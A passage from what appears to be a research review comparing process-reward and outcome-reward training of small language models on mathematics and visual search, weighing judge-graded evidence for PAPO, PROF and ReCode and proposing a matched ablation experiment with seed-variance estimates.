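| Mang and colleagues | 57.9% → 83.9% | Correct with sound reasoning, 26.7% → 62.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also supplied the training rubrics and grades |
| Chen and colleagues | 33.98% → 44.26% | Search quality, 82.08 → 84.77 | Apparently the judge that supplied the reward |
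| Tan and colleagues | 46.3% → 51.3% | Correct answers with an explicit check, 22.7% → 47.7% | Presence of checking steps |
| Ye and colleagues | 49.9% → 51.7% | Correct answers with flawed reasoning, 8% → 6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in training |

The rows aren't on a common scale. For example, Mang and colleagues' figures count a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeds. Still, the one row with a separate model as grader shows only a small improvement, which is a reason to discount the others somewhat. Agrawal and colleagues' test also calls for caution, because a second scorer reversed the training scorer's ranking. An explicit check doesn't prove that the reasoning is better, either.

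Ye and colleagues also used a measure that needs no judge. They took problems that both policies had solved, cut each solution off after each step, and generated eight continuations. The share that reached the right answer was higher for PROF on all five benchmarks, by 9.2% to 37.4%. This supports the view that PROF improves the reasoning steps, but a policy that is better at finishing solutions could score higher without better earlier steps.

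Better reasoning might help the policy solve new problems even if it doesn't raise the success rate in training. Tan and colleagues report that outcome rewards during training followed similar paths with and without PAPO, levelling off between 55% and 62%, but that PAPO did better on the tests. This could be because the policy trained with PAPO relied less on shortcuts that work only for familiar problems. However, the range is wide enough that training accuracy could also have differed by several points.

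### A matched experiment

The evidence comes from small models (at most 14 billion parameters in PAPO and 7 billion in ReCode) and mostly from mathematics. Tan and colleagues ran their main comparison with three random seeds, but Chen and colleagues repeated only their two-stage experiment. ReCode's results are based on one deterministic answer per problem. Tan and colleagues also report each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmark, which favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.

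Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute their gains to centering process scores and discounting uneven ones, rather than to simply adding them. A fair comparison therefore has to vary one part of the calculation at a time. Its main arms would be the outcome reward, the product and PAPO, all with the same starting model, problems, judge and number of rollouts. Each of the following changes would test one explanation.

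| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Widen the product's gap between correct answers in mixed groups to match PAPO's | The product catches up, so shared normalization was suppressing quality |
| Halve the product's advantages in all-correct groups | The product improves with its mixed groups unchanged, so all-correct groups counted for too much |
| Have the same judge give fine scores instead of three grades | The product improves in mathematics, so ties were holding it back |
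| Give the judge a more detailed reference | The product and PAPO both improve, so the information in the score was the limit |
| Shuffle the real scores among correct answers to each problem | The gains disappear, so they came from the judge's ranking |

Running the comparison on both mathematics and visual search would show whether the result depends on the task. The visual model should start from the gentler training on examples, so that repairing damage from earlier training isn't mistaken for a benefit of the quality score. Researchers should choose checkpoints using separate problems and have the correct answers assessed by graders that weren't used in training.

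Accuracy in PAPO's main runs with the 7-billion-parameter model varied between seeds by about 0.7 points. With that much variation, five runs per arm would usually be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points, but detecting one as small as the product's 0.4 points would take about 50 runs per arm.
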